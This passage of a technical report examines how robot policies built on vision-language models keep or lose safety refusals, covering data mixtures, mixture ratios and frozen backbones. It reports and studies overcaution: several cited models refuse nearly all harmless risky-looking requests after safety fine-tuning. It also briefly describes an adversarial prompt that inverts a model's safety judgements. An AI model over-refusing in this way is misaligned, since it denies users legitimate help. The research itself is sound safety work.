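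The obvious remedy is to add refusals. If a developer adds only refusals, though, the model can satisfy the training data by refusing every request that sounds dangerous. Suppose a model can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Let $r$ be the share of such requests that the training data answers with a refusal, and $p$ the model's probability of refusing. Counting only the choice between refusing and answering, the average loss is

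$$\ell(p)=-r\log p-(1-r)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=r$. If every dangerous-sounding request in the data ends in a refusal, then $r=1$ and the best the model can do is refuse them all. Adding harmless look-alikes with helpful answers lowers $r$. It also makes it worthwhile to learn the difference, because a model that can tell the two apart can push this loss to nearly zero.

Fine-tuning on VLGuard, a safety training set that Zong and colleagues built, can sharply increase refusals of harmless requests. In *SafeGRPO*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with images that look risky. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 21% of them before fine-tuning on VLGuard and 95% afterwards. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* also cites these figures. The 4-billion-parameter version's refusal rate rose from 27.0% to 98.3%, while its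 safety score on FigStep, a test that hides harmful instructions in pictures of text, rose from 88.1% to 96.3%. This is a poor trade-off for a household robot, which will receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

*One Model, Two Modes* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the same with newer models that can answer directly or after written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B answered 86.5% of the MOSSBench requests in both modes before VLGuard fine-tuning and 3.7% after. On a hard set of harmful requests, the share it handled safely in both modes rose from 40.5% to 91.7%, but a model that refuses nearly everything would also score well on that test. Qwen3.5-4B's average score on general image benchmarks fell by 8 points without reasoning and 11 with it.

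VLGuard may not have this effect in every training recipe, because the other data in the mixture matters at least as much as the refusals. Wang and colleagues themselves credit the VLGuard paper with showing that mixing general instruction data into the safety training reduces over-refusal.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, published in October 2026, has the most useful test of this. Its training mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B has 3,068 examples with three roles:

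- 120 harmful requests with refusals, of which 100 ask for a box around something in the picture and 20 ask for a text answer
- 1,400 harmless requests on similar subjects with helpful answers, 400 of them boxes and 1,000 text
- 1,548 ordinary object-locating tasks, meant to preserve the model's ability to give coordinates

Refusals are therefore only about 4% of the mixture. The researchers retrained the model from the same starting point without parts of the data. The table gives percentages. The second column shows the range over three tests of harmful requests for a box. The third shows refusals of harmless box requests, first those related to direct harm and then those related to stereotypes.

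| Training data | Harmful box requests refused | Harmless box requests refused | MOSSBench requests refused | Objects located correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5–15 | 1.0 and 0.3 | 15.3 | 65.5 |
| Full mixture | 69–97 | 3.7 and 1.3 | 24.7 | 65.4 |
| No harmless look-alikes | 99.8–100 | 68.0 and 100 | 91.3 | 65.1 |
| No ordinary locating tasks | 74–96 | 5.3 and 1.3 | 26.3 | 66.7 |
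| No harmless examples with coordinates | 99–100 | 100 and 100 | 30.3 | 6.7 |
| No safety examples with text answers | 71–94 | 4.3 and 2.3 | 55.0 | 68.2 |

Without the harmless look-alikes, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, but also every harmless box request in the stereotype test. In one look-alike from the training data, the model is told which of two people in a photograph holds a PhD and leads a research project, then asked who the researcher is, so it can answer without relying on a stereotype. The 1,548 locating tasks were still in the mixture and made no visible difference, so ordinary harmless data is a poor substitute for harmless data that resembles the harmful requests. Similarly, thousands of demonstrations of stacking cups may do little to stop a robot from refusing to hand someone a bread knife.

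Removing the locating tasks alone changed very little. According to the paper's main text, these tasks prevent a distinct failure, but that failure appeared only when the harmless look-alikes with boxes were also removed. The model then located only 6.7% of objects correctly because it had mostly stopped giving coordinates. It also scored almost perfectly on harmful requests because the judge counted empty answers as refusals, so this score can't distinguish a safe model from one that has stopped working.

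Adding placeholder coordinates to the refusals, which kept them in the usual output format, partly fixed the problem. With the same shortage of data, the model still located 52.5% of objects. But it was no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and refused at least 95% of the harmless box requests.

The model in the bottom row of the table had no safety examples in text form and learned to refuse from box requests alone, yet it refused 85% to 96% of harmful questions in text, more than before. Refusals taught only in text did not carry over to boxes, as the previous section described. But the model without text safety data also refused 55.0% of the MOSSBench requests, more than double the rate with the full mixture, because it had no harmless look-alikes with text answers. This suggests that harmless examples work mainly for the kind of output they use. If so, a developer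 who teaches refusals as movements would want dangerous-looking but harmless commands that the robot carries out, as well as harmless conversations.

The subject of the refusal examples also mattered. None of the training data came from the physical-harm test, yet the full mixture raised refusals of its box requests from 4.9% to 68.9%. The model then refused 97.2% of requests that would hurt a person, but only 59.0% of those that would damage the robot and 64.0% of those that would damage property. Training on the direct-harm examples alone raised the overall refusal rate to 82.9%, higher than the full mixture did, while training on the stereotype examples alone raised it to only 25.6%. Anyone building a dataset for a robot should probably start with dangerous acts.

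All of these runs included some refusals in their training data. A run without any would have been the closest match to a robot policy co-trained only on VQA, and it would have shown how many refusals harmless data preserves by itself.

All of these experiments, including those with VLGuard, used VLMs that output text or coordinates. None of the models learned robot actions, so any conclusion about robot policies is an inference. That inference seems fairly safe for over-refusal in text, since a policy that still converses learns its answers with the same loss, but it is much less safe for movements. The fine-tuning runs were also short and had no robot demonstrations competing with the safety data.

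### Taking the answers from the original model

The grounding study used self-distillation to get helpful answers to the 1,400 harmless requests, meaning that the answers came from the same model it was about to train. The original Qwen3-VL-8B answered each request, and a judge model checked the response. The study kept a response for training only if it did not refuse and identified the right person or object. For VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning, the study also dropped answers whose reasoning was empty, cut off or incoherent.

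The attraction of the method is clearest in the loss. Let $p_0$ be the original model's distribution over answers to a request $x$, and $p_\theta$ that of the model in training. If the target answers $y$ come from $p_0$, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_0}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=H(p_0)+\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\Vert\,p_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(p_0)$ measures how varied the original model's answers are and doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. At the start of training the two models are identical, so on average these examples don't change the weights. As training on refusals or robot demonstrations moves the model away from the original, the divergence grows and these examples start to move the model back toward it.

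Answers from a person or another model would change the weights from the first step, if only by teaching a different style. After filtering, the equality is only approximate because the training data no longer includes the model's wrong answers or needless refusals, but this difference is small and useful.

The study did not compare self-distilled answers with answers from other sources, so it doesn't show how much of the low over-refusal comes from self-distillation. The case for using self-distillation rests on the argument about the loss.

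A robot developer could apply the same procedure to refusals by giving the backbone a large set of harmful requests before robot training, keeping its refusals, and mixing them into the robot data. This would target refusal retention directly. The grounding study self-distilled only helpful answers, so it did not test this approach. The backbone can supply refusals only for requests it already refuses. Qwen3-VL-8B would produce many refusals of requests to hurt people but few of requests to wreck the robot. PaliGemma never learned to refuse, so it would produce almost none, and its refusals would have to come from another model or from people.

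### How other safety mixtures divide their data

Wang and colleagues protect the original model's behaviour in a different way. Their method, DuoAlign, uses reinforcement learning, so the model writes its own answers during training and receives a score for each. The training set has 4,000 examples:

| Kind of example | Number | Share | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,500 | 37.5% | A safe answer, which may be a refusal or a warning |
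| Harmless requests that look risky | 1,500 | 37.5% | A harmless and helpful answer, with a penalty for refusing |
| Mathematics problems with images | 700 | 17.5% | A correct result |
| General instructions | 300 | 7.5% | Nothing |

The general instructions earn no reward because they are there only to limit change. A penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model on all four kinds of data, and it is five times as heavy on the general instructions as on the rest. In the first half of training, Wang and colleagues keep a harmful request only if the original model gives at least one unsafe answer in eight attempts. That makes sense for teaching new refusals, but to retain existing ones a developer would want requests that the backbone already refuses and might stop refusing.

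With this recipe, the share of hard harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B handled safely in both modes rose from 40.5% to 67.6%, and the share of MOSSBench requests it answered fell from 86.5% to 81.6%. Training on VLGuard made the model much safer on the first measure, but it then answered very few of the MOSSBench requests. The main experiments vary the rewards and how the two modes interact but not the data proportions, so they don't test whether 37.5% is a good share.

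HoliSafe fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 10,215 of its safety examples, mixed with different amounts of general conversation in which the model helps the user. It measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused harmless ones.

| General examples added | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| 5,000 | 14.1% | 0.6% |
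| 10,000 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| 15,000 | 19.2% | 0.1% |

They chose 10,000, which makes about half the mixture safety data. The safety half also contains harmless pictures with harmless questions and normal answers, so refusals make up less than 50% of the mixture. Those harmless pairs probably explain why over-refusal was only 1.0% with no general data. Adding 15,000 general examples reduced over-refusal by less than one percentage point, while the success rate of harmful requests nearly doubled.

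Both measures detect refusals by matching stock phrases, and the list includes single words such as "illegal" and "harmful". A helpful answer that mentions a harmful chemical could therefore count as a refusal, and so could a dangerous answer with a warning attached. The harmless requests came from HoliSafe's test set and may be easier than those in MOSSBench.

Refusals made up 4% of the grounding study's mixture and a much larger share of HoliSafe's, and both models still answered most harmless requests. This suggests there is no single correct percentage. It matters more that the data includes harmless requests similar enough to the harmful ones to teach the model the difference. Robot demonstrations also take up part of every batch, so the developer has to set the ratio of robot data to other data.

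### Safety training in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind has gone further than most developers in adding safety data to robot models, and its reports show where in the system it put the data. Each generation has an embodied reasoning model, which is a VLM that interprets scenes and makes plans, and a separate action model that produces movements. The first report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), describes both as descendants of Gemini 2.0. The safety training they inherit from it targets hate speech, sexual content, improper medical advice and the disclosure of personal information, and little of it concerns a robot's physical actions.

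The inherited training did not cover pointing, a new kind of output for the reasoning model. The developers fine-tuned both Gemini 2.0 and the reasoning model to decline pointing requests that would require a biased guess about someone, and the rejection rate rose from 20% to 96%. The grounding study later measured the same gap between text and coordinates in other models. In both cases, the remedy was to train refusals in the kind of output that needed them.

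The developers built the ASIMOV datasets to cover physical danger, using questions about images and written scenarios. In one example, a robot chef is told to "Pour the boiling liquid directly into the trash bin", and the model has to judge whether this is undesirable. Another example, based on hospital injury records, concerns an 82-year-old who might balance on a chair to reach a mug. The developers trained the reasoning model on such examples after its main training, then measured how often its yes-or-no judgements matched people's.

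The trained model and ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash scored about the same. The extra training helped more when an adversarial prompt told the model to swap its ideas of desirable and undesirable, because it reduced the loss of accuracy. A constitution, which *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) defines as a set of safety rules in plain language at the start of the prompt, also reduced the loss. Because the rules are in the prompt rather than the weights, robot training can't erase them, though it could weaken the model's tendency to follow them.

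ASIMOV differs from refusal data because its questions are about whether an instruction is dangerous, which prompts the model to look for danger. A robot receives only the instruction, so a model could label the boiling liquid correctly every time and still pour it when told to. The safety section of *Gemini Robotics* reports no equivalent test of the action model, so these results measure neither refusals during robot control nor manipulation success.

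The next report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which includes videos and tasks in which the model must respect a particular robot's limits. In one task, the instructions state that each arm can carry 10 kilograms and that the robot can't lift anything over 20, and the model must point only to objects the robot could lift. This task is closer to a robot's work than a yes-or-no question, because the answer selects an object to act on. A version of the reasoning model with extra training to think about safety did best on these tasks, a result that *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) also reports. The developers also used one model to invent attacks on another and trained on the results, which reduced problems such as pointing to objects that aren't there.

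The second generation followed in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) reports that the new reasoning model, which builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, complies with the general content policies about as well as that model does. This is weak evidence that it would refuse requests for physical harm, because in the grounding study Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, refused 27.4% of them in text and 3.7% when it had to point. The robotics version may well do better, since it had additional training and improved on tests of following safety instructions and noticing people nearby, but those tests don't measure refusal of harmful requests.

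A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to doing so. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that one part tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls when it works with an action model. That would measure a decision made during robot control, but the reasoning model would still be the one making it.

The action models also learn from more than robot recordings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2026) lists images, text, and robot sensor and action data as training material for the version that runs on the robot itself, and mentions safety filtering. It recommends connecting the action model to an embodied reasoning model that judges whether a task is safe, and using low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. The reasoning model then has to refuse unsafe tasks, and it isn't trained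 on the robot demonstrations that might erase its conversational training. This protection depends on every command going through the reasoning model first.

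## Setting the mixture ratio and the order of training

A developer who trains one model on both robot movements and refusals has to decide how often each kind of data appears and at what stage of training. Published recipes usually give the first as a mixture ratio, such as nine robot samples for each sample of other data (9:1). But two developers can use the same ratio and the same refusal conversations, and one can still give the refusals several times as much influence over the weights.

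### How a ratio acts on the weights

In each training step, the software computes a gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight, and moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Every sample in the batch contributes to this gradient. For a source of data $k$, let $p_k$ be the probability of drawing a sample from it, $w_k$ the weight on its loss, $n_k$ the average number of answer tokens in a sample, and $g_k$ the average size of the gradient from one token. If the loss adds up over tokens, the source's share of the gradient is roughly

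$$s_k=\frac{p_k\,w_k\,n_k\,g_k}{\sum_j p_j\,w_j\,n_j\,g_j}.$$

A flow-matching sample has no answer tokens, so for the flow-matching loss $n_k$ is 1 and $g_k$ is the gradient from the whole sample. The mixture ratio sets only $p_k$.

The value of $n_k$ can greatly change each source's share of the gradient. Suppose a tenth of the text samples are refusals averaging 30 tokens, and the rest are image questions with 3-token answers. If every token produces a gradient of the same size, the refusals supply 53% of the text gradient. Averaging the loss within each answer first would cut that to 10%. In this example, a recipe that gives the mixture ratio but not the averaging method leaves the refusals' share uncertain by a factor of about five.

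The size of $g_k$ changes during training. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that token. A refusal token with a probability of 0.99 hardly changes the weights. If robot training lowers that probability to 0.5, the gradient becomes fifty times as large. A small share of refusal examples may therefore be enough to preserve refusals the model has already learned, because their gradient grows as robot training makes them less likely. A backbone that never learned to refuse, such as PaliGemma, probably needs a larger share.

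Loss weights are necessary because cross-entropy on words and squared error on movements come in different units. In *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot reports that its policy's flow-matching loss is about a hundred times smaller than its cross-entropy losses, so it multiplies the cross-entropy losses by 0.01. Lin and colleagues use 0.02. *CogACT2* (2026) uses 0.1 in one of its comparisons and attributes that value to π0.5 and Qwen-VLA. These weights don't show how much each developer prioritizes text, because the size of a flow-matching loss depends on how each system scales its movements and averages its errors. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes tuning the weights until the two gradients are of similar size. This is better than matching the losses, since a large loss can have a small gradient.

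In Wall-OSS-0.5, flow matching accounted for only about 5% of the change in the backbone after the early part of training. The rest came from two cross-entropy losses, one for predicting action tokens and one for answering in text. The changes due to the text data were largely orthogonal to those due to the movement data, so they neither helped nor cancelled each other much. This is encouraging for co-training, but the text data consisted of captions, image questions and robot scenes. Training a model to refuse to pour bleach into a kettle may conflict more directly with demonstrations of pouring.

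In Microsoft's *Rho* (2026), the ratio of robot data to image questions is 9:1 counted in training updates but 72:1 counted in samples. Each update uses only one kind of batch, and a robot batch has 3,072 samples while a question batch has 384. The developers also multiply the loss on the questions by 0.02. This matters only because they don't scale the robot loss the same way. Rho's optimiser, AdamW, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so multiplying both losses by 0.02 would have changed almost nothing.

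### From 1:1 to 9:1

Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 on demonstrations collected with 13 robots over 17 months and on web datasets, the largest of which had about a billion image-text pairs. Sampling in proportion to size would have left very little robot data in each batch, so they raised its sampling weight. Robot data made up about 50% of the training mixture for the version built on the VLM PaLI-X and about 66% for the version built on PaLM-E. The appendix gives no reason for the difference. Because RT-2 writes movements as tokens, they could use the same next-token loss for both kinds of data, which avoided combining losses with mismatched units.

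Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use three robot samples for every image-text sample in *ChatVLA* and write that this follows RT-2, but RT-2's figures are different. Later in the paper, they credit the 3:1 ratio to ECoT, a policy that writes out its reasoning before it moves. The correct citation for the 3:1 ratio is therefore ChatVLA, not RT-2.

Newer policies use a much smaller share of text. Wall-OSS-0.5 and the policies of Lin and colleagues both use a 9:1 ratio. In *Qwen-VLA*'s pretraining data, general image-and-text data makes up 3.4%, questions about where things are in a picture 2.5%, questions about driving scenes 2.4%, and captions of movements 0.2%. These total 8.5%, and nearly all the rest is movement data, including human hand movements and navigation.

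| Policy | Robot to other data | Share of other data |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2 on PaLI-X | about 1:1 | 50% |
| RT-2 on PaLM-E | about 2:1 | 34% |
| ChatVLA, second phase | 3:1 | 25% |
| Lin and colleagues | 9:1 | 10% |
| Wall-OSS-0.5 | 9:1 | 10% |
| Qwen-VLA | about 11:1 | 8.5% |
| Rho, counted in samples | 72:1 | 1.4% |

Part of the reason is probably that developers now have more robot data. Qwen-VLA's public recordings alone come to more than 10,000 hours. Newer policies also tend to have an action expert that starts from random weights and has to learn movement entirely from the demonstrations. A developer who adds refusals to one of these mixtures has to fit them into the small share that isn't robot data. If a tenth of Qwen-VLA's text data were about safety, that safety data would make up less than 1% of the mixture. Even a large collection of text data may include no refusals. *Qwen-RobotManip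 Technical Report* (2026) describes about 28 million image-and-text samples, in categories ranging from captions and documents to plain text, and none of the categories is about refusals.

Lin and colleagues are among the few who tested the ratio and the loss weight directly, varying one at a time while training policies on both robot data and image questions. Raising either the share of image questions or the weight on their loss lowered success on tasks from the training data. Setting either too low lost much of co-training's benefit on unfamiliar tasks and in altered scenes. They settled on a ratio of 9:1 and a loss weight of 0.02. Rho uses the same two values and the same two collections of image questions, so the match may be due more to borrowing than to independent discovery.

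Both groups chose their settings based on manipulation success, and neither measured refusals. The best ratio for picking up unfamiliar objects could easily be too low to preserve refusals, or higher than necessary.

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Actions as Language* that the mixture ratio is hard to tune because each candidate requires another training run and more trials on a real robot. They use this as an argument for avoiding co-training altogether. Lin and colleagues' training times support the claim that tuning is hard. One phase took about 64 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors, or roughly 1,000 processor-hours. At that rate, trying every combination of three ratios and three loss weights would take over 9,000 processor-hours, not counting robot trials.

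A developer could run fewer robot trials by keeping the share of robot data at a value that already works, such as 90%, and varying only how much of the remaining 10% is safety data. The policy would still train on the same number of demonstrations, so its manipulation success should change less from run to run, and the developer could compare refusals without using a robot. The best candidates would still need a few robot trials.

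Safety data would then displace other text. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) observed such displacement when comparing data sources over a fixed number of training steps. Image captions improved robot success more than any other single source. A mixture of several sources scored 82.5 on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, slightly below captions alone, probably because the model trained on fewer captions. Text-only instructions also improved robot success over training on robot data alone. This suggests that refusal conversations without images needn't harm a policy's movements, although the study did not include refusals.

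### ChatVLA's two phases and its ratio test

Zhou and colleagues changed the order of training as well as the ratio. When they mixed robot data with questions about images from the start, the robot completed far fewer tasks. They therefore trained first on robot data, with short written reasoning attached to the demonstrations, and then on robot data and image-text data together at a ratio of 3:1.

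ChatVLA justifies this order with spurious forgetting, the idea that robot training leaves much of the model's knowledge in place but breaks the link between that knowledge and its answers. The evidence is that question-answering scores were zero after training on robot data alone but higher when the demonstrations included written reasoning. The reasoning followed fixed templates and can't have taught the model to read charts or documents, so some of that ability must have survived. But the recovery was modest. DiffusionVLA, a policy that trains on reasoning of this kind, scored 7.5 on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, compared with 79.7 for the base model, Qwen2-VL. ChatVLA scored 71.2 after its second phase.

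If refusals disappear in the same way, a fairly small number of them in the second phase could bring back many more, including refusals of requests absent from the training data. If robot training damages the representations that refusals depend on, the same examples would mostly teach the model to refuse those requests and close variants. A developer could check which is happening by restoring refusals on one subject, such as poisons, and testing whether refusals on another, such as fire, also return. ChatVLA's experiments don't settle this because they didn't include tests of refusals.

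Zhou and colleagues then varied the ratio in the second phase and kept the number of training steps fixed. They write the ratio with image-text data first, and the table below reverses the order. The scores are percentages on five of their twelve tests of question answering and image understanding.

| Robot to image-text data | MMMU | MMStar | TextVQA | ChartQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
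| 3:1 | 37.4 | 47.2 | 71.2 | 59.9 | 57.0 |
| 1:1 | 36.1 | 44.7 | 72.6 | 62.6 | 57.9 |
| 1:3 | 35.3 | 45.3 | 72.7 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, no robot training | 41.1 | 48.0 | 79.7 | 73.5 | 62.9 |

The 3:1 mixture scored highest on seven of the twelve tests and the 1:3 mixture on the other five, so their conclusion that less image-text data gave better results holds for only some of the tests. Most of the differences are small enough that a second training run might reverse them. It is safer to conclude that tripling the share of image-text data, from 25% to 75%, made little difference to understanding overall. The table has no figures for robot success or refusals, so it can't show which ratio is best for a robot or for safety.

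TextVQA is one of the datasets in the image-text mixture, and its score rose slightly as the mixture's share grew. The score on MMMU, which asks college-level questions, fell. Zhou and colleagues note that their mixture lacks the specialist knowledge some MMMU subjects require. These differences of about two points could be chance, but they are what one would expect if a larger share mainly strengthens the abilities that the data exercises. The mixture also contains no refusals, which is another reason to doubt that adding image questions would preserve a model's refusals.

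A second phase also has a practical advantage for safety data. Refusals learned early must persist through all the robot training that follows, whereas those learned in the last phase are exposed only to the robot data mixed in with them. However, Lin and colleagues found that image questions helped the robot most when they were present in both phases, so moving all the text to the end could lose some of that benefit. Keeping general image questions throughout and concentrating the safety data near the end is compatible with both findings.

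### How often a small safety set repeats

Safety datasets are small, and robot training is long, so the model can see each safety example many times. With batches of 256 samples, a 9:1 ratio of robot to non-robot data, and safety data as a tenth of the non-robot share, an average batch has 25.6 non-robot samples, of which about 2.6 are safety samples. Over 100,000 steps, the model draws 256,000 safety samples, or about 51 passes through a set of 5,000 examples.

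Each batch still contains very little safety data. With random sampling, about 8% of batches would have none. If half the safety examples are refusals and half are helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, about 28% of batches would contain no refusal. Over the whole run, though, each refusal would be repeated many times.

General data repeats far less. The larger PaLI-X version of RT-2 trained for 80,000 steps with batches of 2,048, half of them web data. That is about 82 million draws from a collection of more than a billion examples, so most of the collection was never used. Wall-OSS-0.5 has about 90 million image-and-text samples and used batches of 8,192. If its final checkpoint came after 400,000 steps, it went through those samples three to four times. These runs therefore can't show whether 51 passes over a safety set would be harmless.

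The main risk is memorisation. After dozens of passes, the model may give near-certain probability to every refusal in the set because it has learned those particular requests. The gradient from these samples then almost vanishes, by the $1-q$ rule above. Robot training could keep weakening refusals of other requests, and the safety data would no longer counteract it. The developer would see a safety loss near zero and might conclude that the refusals were secure. The developer could detect the problem only by testing the model on harmful requests kept out of training.

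Repetition could also make the model rely on accidental features of the set. If every request about bleach ends in a refusal, fifty passes over the set may teach the model to refuse whenever it sees a bottle of bleach, even when someone asks it to put the bottle away. Harmless look-alikes reduce this risk, but they repeat just as often, and the model can memorise them as exceptions without learning what makes them harmless. These risks follow from how the loss works, but none of the robot studies discussed here tested them with a safety set.

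The sampling rule determines how much the set repeats. Wall-OSS-0.5 addresses a similar imbalance among its robot tasks by giving each group a weight equal to the square root of its size. Common tasks still appear more often, but rare ones get more than their proportional share. The table applies three rules to an invented mixture of 5,000 safety examples and 2 million image questions, with the same 9:1 ratio, batch size and number of steps as before.

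| Sampling rule for non-robot data | Safety share of non-robot data | Safety samples per batch | Passes over the safety set |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | 0.25% | 0.06 | 1.3 |
| Square root of size | 4.8% | 1.2 | 24 |
| Fixed at one tenth | 10% | 2.6 | 51 |

Proportional sampling avoids repetition, but a safety example appears only about once every 16 batches. That may be too rare to counter the robot data. The square-root rule is a reasonable compromise, though 24 passes over the safety data is still a lot.

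A larger safety set would help more than any sampling rule. With 50,000 examples, filling the fixed tenth of the mixture would take only five passes over the set. The developer could supply some of the extra examples by rewording existing requests and pairing them with new photographs. Wall-OSS-0.5's developers similarly paraphrase robot instructions so that the policy doesn't overfit to particular wording. A reworded request is less useful than one about a new danger, however, because the model can still memorise the danger. Collecting refusals from the backbone would take less work than writing new examples by hand.

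### The last fine-tuning

Before deploying a broadly trained policy, developers or their customers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations from one robot, and often of one task. If this last stage uses only those demonstrations, nothing in the loss preserves the model's text answers, so earlier co-training can only provide a better starting point.

Rho's developers use the 9:1 mixture of updates for longer than many developers do. They keep it while training the model on many kinds of robot and while adapting it to a particular type, then fine-tune the model for a task on robot demonstrations alone. The backbone's learning rate, which controls the size of each step, peaks at 0.000001 in the first stage and is 0.0001 in the last, so each step in the last stage can move the backbone roughly a hundred times as far. On one simulated benchmark, the last stage runs for 40,000 steps.

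Some effect of the earlier mixing survives robot-only fine-tuning. After 20,000 steps of it on that benchmark, the version that had trained on image questions succeeded in 62.3% of trials, and the version without them in 55.8%. After 40,000 steps the figures were 67.3% and 65.2%, so the advantage had shrunk from 6.5 points to 2.1. Fine-tuning may have been gradually erasing what the image questions had contributed, or the weaker version may just have been catching up as both improved. These figures measure manipulation success and don't show whether the model still answers questions or refuses requests, since it can keep useful visual features long after it has stopped doing either.

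Wall-OSS-0.5 keeps both the image-and-text data and the action-token loss in the last fine-tuning stage. This doesn't guarantee that every ability survives, because some had already declined in pretraining despite the mixture. Compared with its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the pretrained policy scored 15.0 points lower on RealWorldQA, which tests understanding of everyday photographs, and 21.8 points higher at locating objects for a robot to handle. The text data included 12 million samples made from the robot's own recordings, and the model improved most on the kind of question those samples contain. Developers who want refusals to survive should therefore test them separately, even if they keep the mixture throughout training.

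Qwen-VLA's training has more stages. The developers first freeze the VLM and teach the action expert to produce movements from text alone, so that the untrained expert doesn't disturb the VLM. They then train both parts on the full mixture. After that, one version trains on a range of tasks that still includes image questions, while another, meant for real robots, trains on demonstrations collected by people steering the robot. The first version goes on to reinforcement learning in a simulator, where the only reward is for completing the task, so a policy that declined an instruction would get no reward. If the simulated tasks are all harmless, this stage doesn't teach the model any specific harmful act, but it does reward carrying out whatever the instruction asks. To preserve any refusals the model still had, this stage would need examples that reward declining.

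Adding safety data to the last fine-tuning would take little extra computing. Rho's fine-tuning runs for 40,000 steps with batches of 128. If the mixture were 9:1 robot data to other data, and a tenth of the other data were for safety, the run would draw about 51,000 safety samples, or ten passes over a set of 5,000. Access to the data is a harder problem. Someone who downloads an open policy and trains it on 150 demonstrations of packing a toolbox doesn't have the developer's refusal conversations and has no obvious reason to look for them. Developers who want the effects of co-training to last through later fine-tuning could publish the safety set with the model and include it in the default fine-tuning script.

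Developers could also count refusals just before and just after the last fine-tuning. Karne and Balaji probed the finished π0.5, so they could not separate the effects of broad training from those of later fine-tuning. Counting at both points would show at which stage refusals are lost, and so whether the developer needs a different ratio in pretraining or only needs to continue the mixture through fine-tuning.

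## Freezing, gradient blocking and separate experts

Data mixing lets every weight in the backbone change and relies on the added examples to undo the damage. A developer can also restrict which weights robot training may change. The results below measure manipulation success, instruction following and question answering. They don't measure refusals, so any effect on refusals has to be inferred from which weights each method protects.

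The co-training loss shows where the methods differ. Split the weights into those of the backbone, $\theta_b$, and those of the action expert. If a policy learns action tokens, continuous movements and text together, the gradient on the backbone has three parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{co}}=\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}(\mathcal{D}_R)+\lambda\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}(\mathcal{D}_R)+(1-\lambda)\,\nabla_{\theta_b}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tok}}(\mathcal{D}_T)$$

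The gradient has three parts, which come from the action tokens, the action expert and the text data. Data mixing adds the text part, knowledge insulation removes the action expert's part, and freezing removes all three. The remaining methods change which weights the gradient reaches.

| Method | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixing | Abilities that the added examples exercise | Refusals, if the examples contain none |
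| Frozen backbone | All text answers, including refusals | The robot's movements |
| One frozen vision encoder | One set of image features | The language model and its refusals |
| Knowledge insulation | The backbone, from the action expert's gradients | The backbone, from the action-token gradients |
| Separate feed-forward layers | The layers used for conversation | The shared attention layers, and all robot commands |
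| Small updates (LoRA) | The original weights, which stay unchanged | Any behaviour that a small added change can alter |

### Freezing the backbone

A frozen backbone answers prompts the same way after robot training as before, so it necessarily keeps 100% of its text refusals. Freezing PaliGemma doesn't have this benefit because PaliGemma never learned to refuse.

It is difficult to get a robot with a frozen VLM to work. Driess and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, froze PaliGemma and trained only the robot-specific weights. They report 0% performance, citing the tasks of putting household items in a drawer and folding a shirt. Their scoring gives partial credit, such as a point for opening the drawer, so a score of zero means the robot made no measurable progress. They explain that VLMs have not been trained on robot data and that their features lack what a good policy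 needs. That is plausible, since a model can caption a picture of a mug without encoding exactly where the handle is.

This result comes from one backbone with little training on robot scenes, so other frozen backbones may still work. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, a policy for humanoid robots, starts from a VLM tuned for locating objects and keeps it frozen. ChatVLA-2, the successor to ChatVLA, trains in sequence, and Hancock and colleagues describe its VLM weights as frozen while the action expert learns. In both cases, the backbone could learn useful features before it was frozen.

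A developer who cares about refusals could use the same order: train the backbone on robot scenes and refusal conversations, count its refusals, and freeze it before the last fine-tuning. A customer who then fine-tuned the policy couldn't erase the refusals from its text answers, even without access to the safety data. The backbone should already contain most of the features the task needs, so freezing it would probably hurt performance less than it did for Driess and colleagues. The size of the difference would depend on how much the new task differs from those in the earlier robot data.

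### Freezing one of two vision encoders

A compromise is to freeze only some of the features. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, gave a policy two vision encoders, froze one and trained the other. The language model receives both outputs joined together,

$$z=\big[\,\phi_{\text{frozen}}(o)\;\|\;\phi_{\text{train}}(o)\,\big],$$

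where $o$ is the camera image and the double bar joins two vectors end to end. OpenVLA already has two encoders, so they froze one of them. For π0, which has one, they made a copy and froze that.

They combined this with writing actions as ordinary digits, so that 0.0312 became six characters, and drawing half of each batch from image-and-text data. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rate, in percent, on four simulated manipulation tasks. "Changed visuals" means new backgrounds, table textures, lighting, distracting objects and camera positions.

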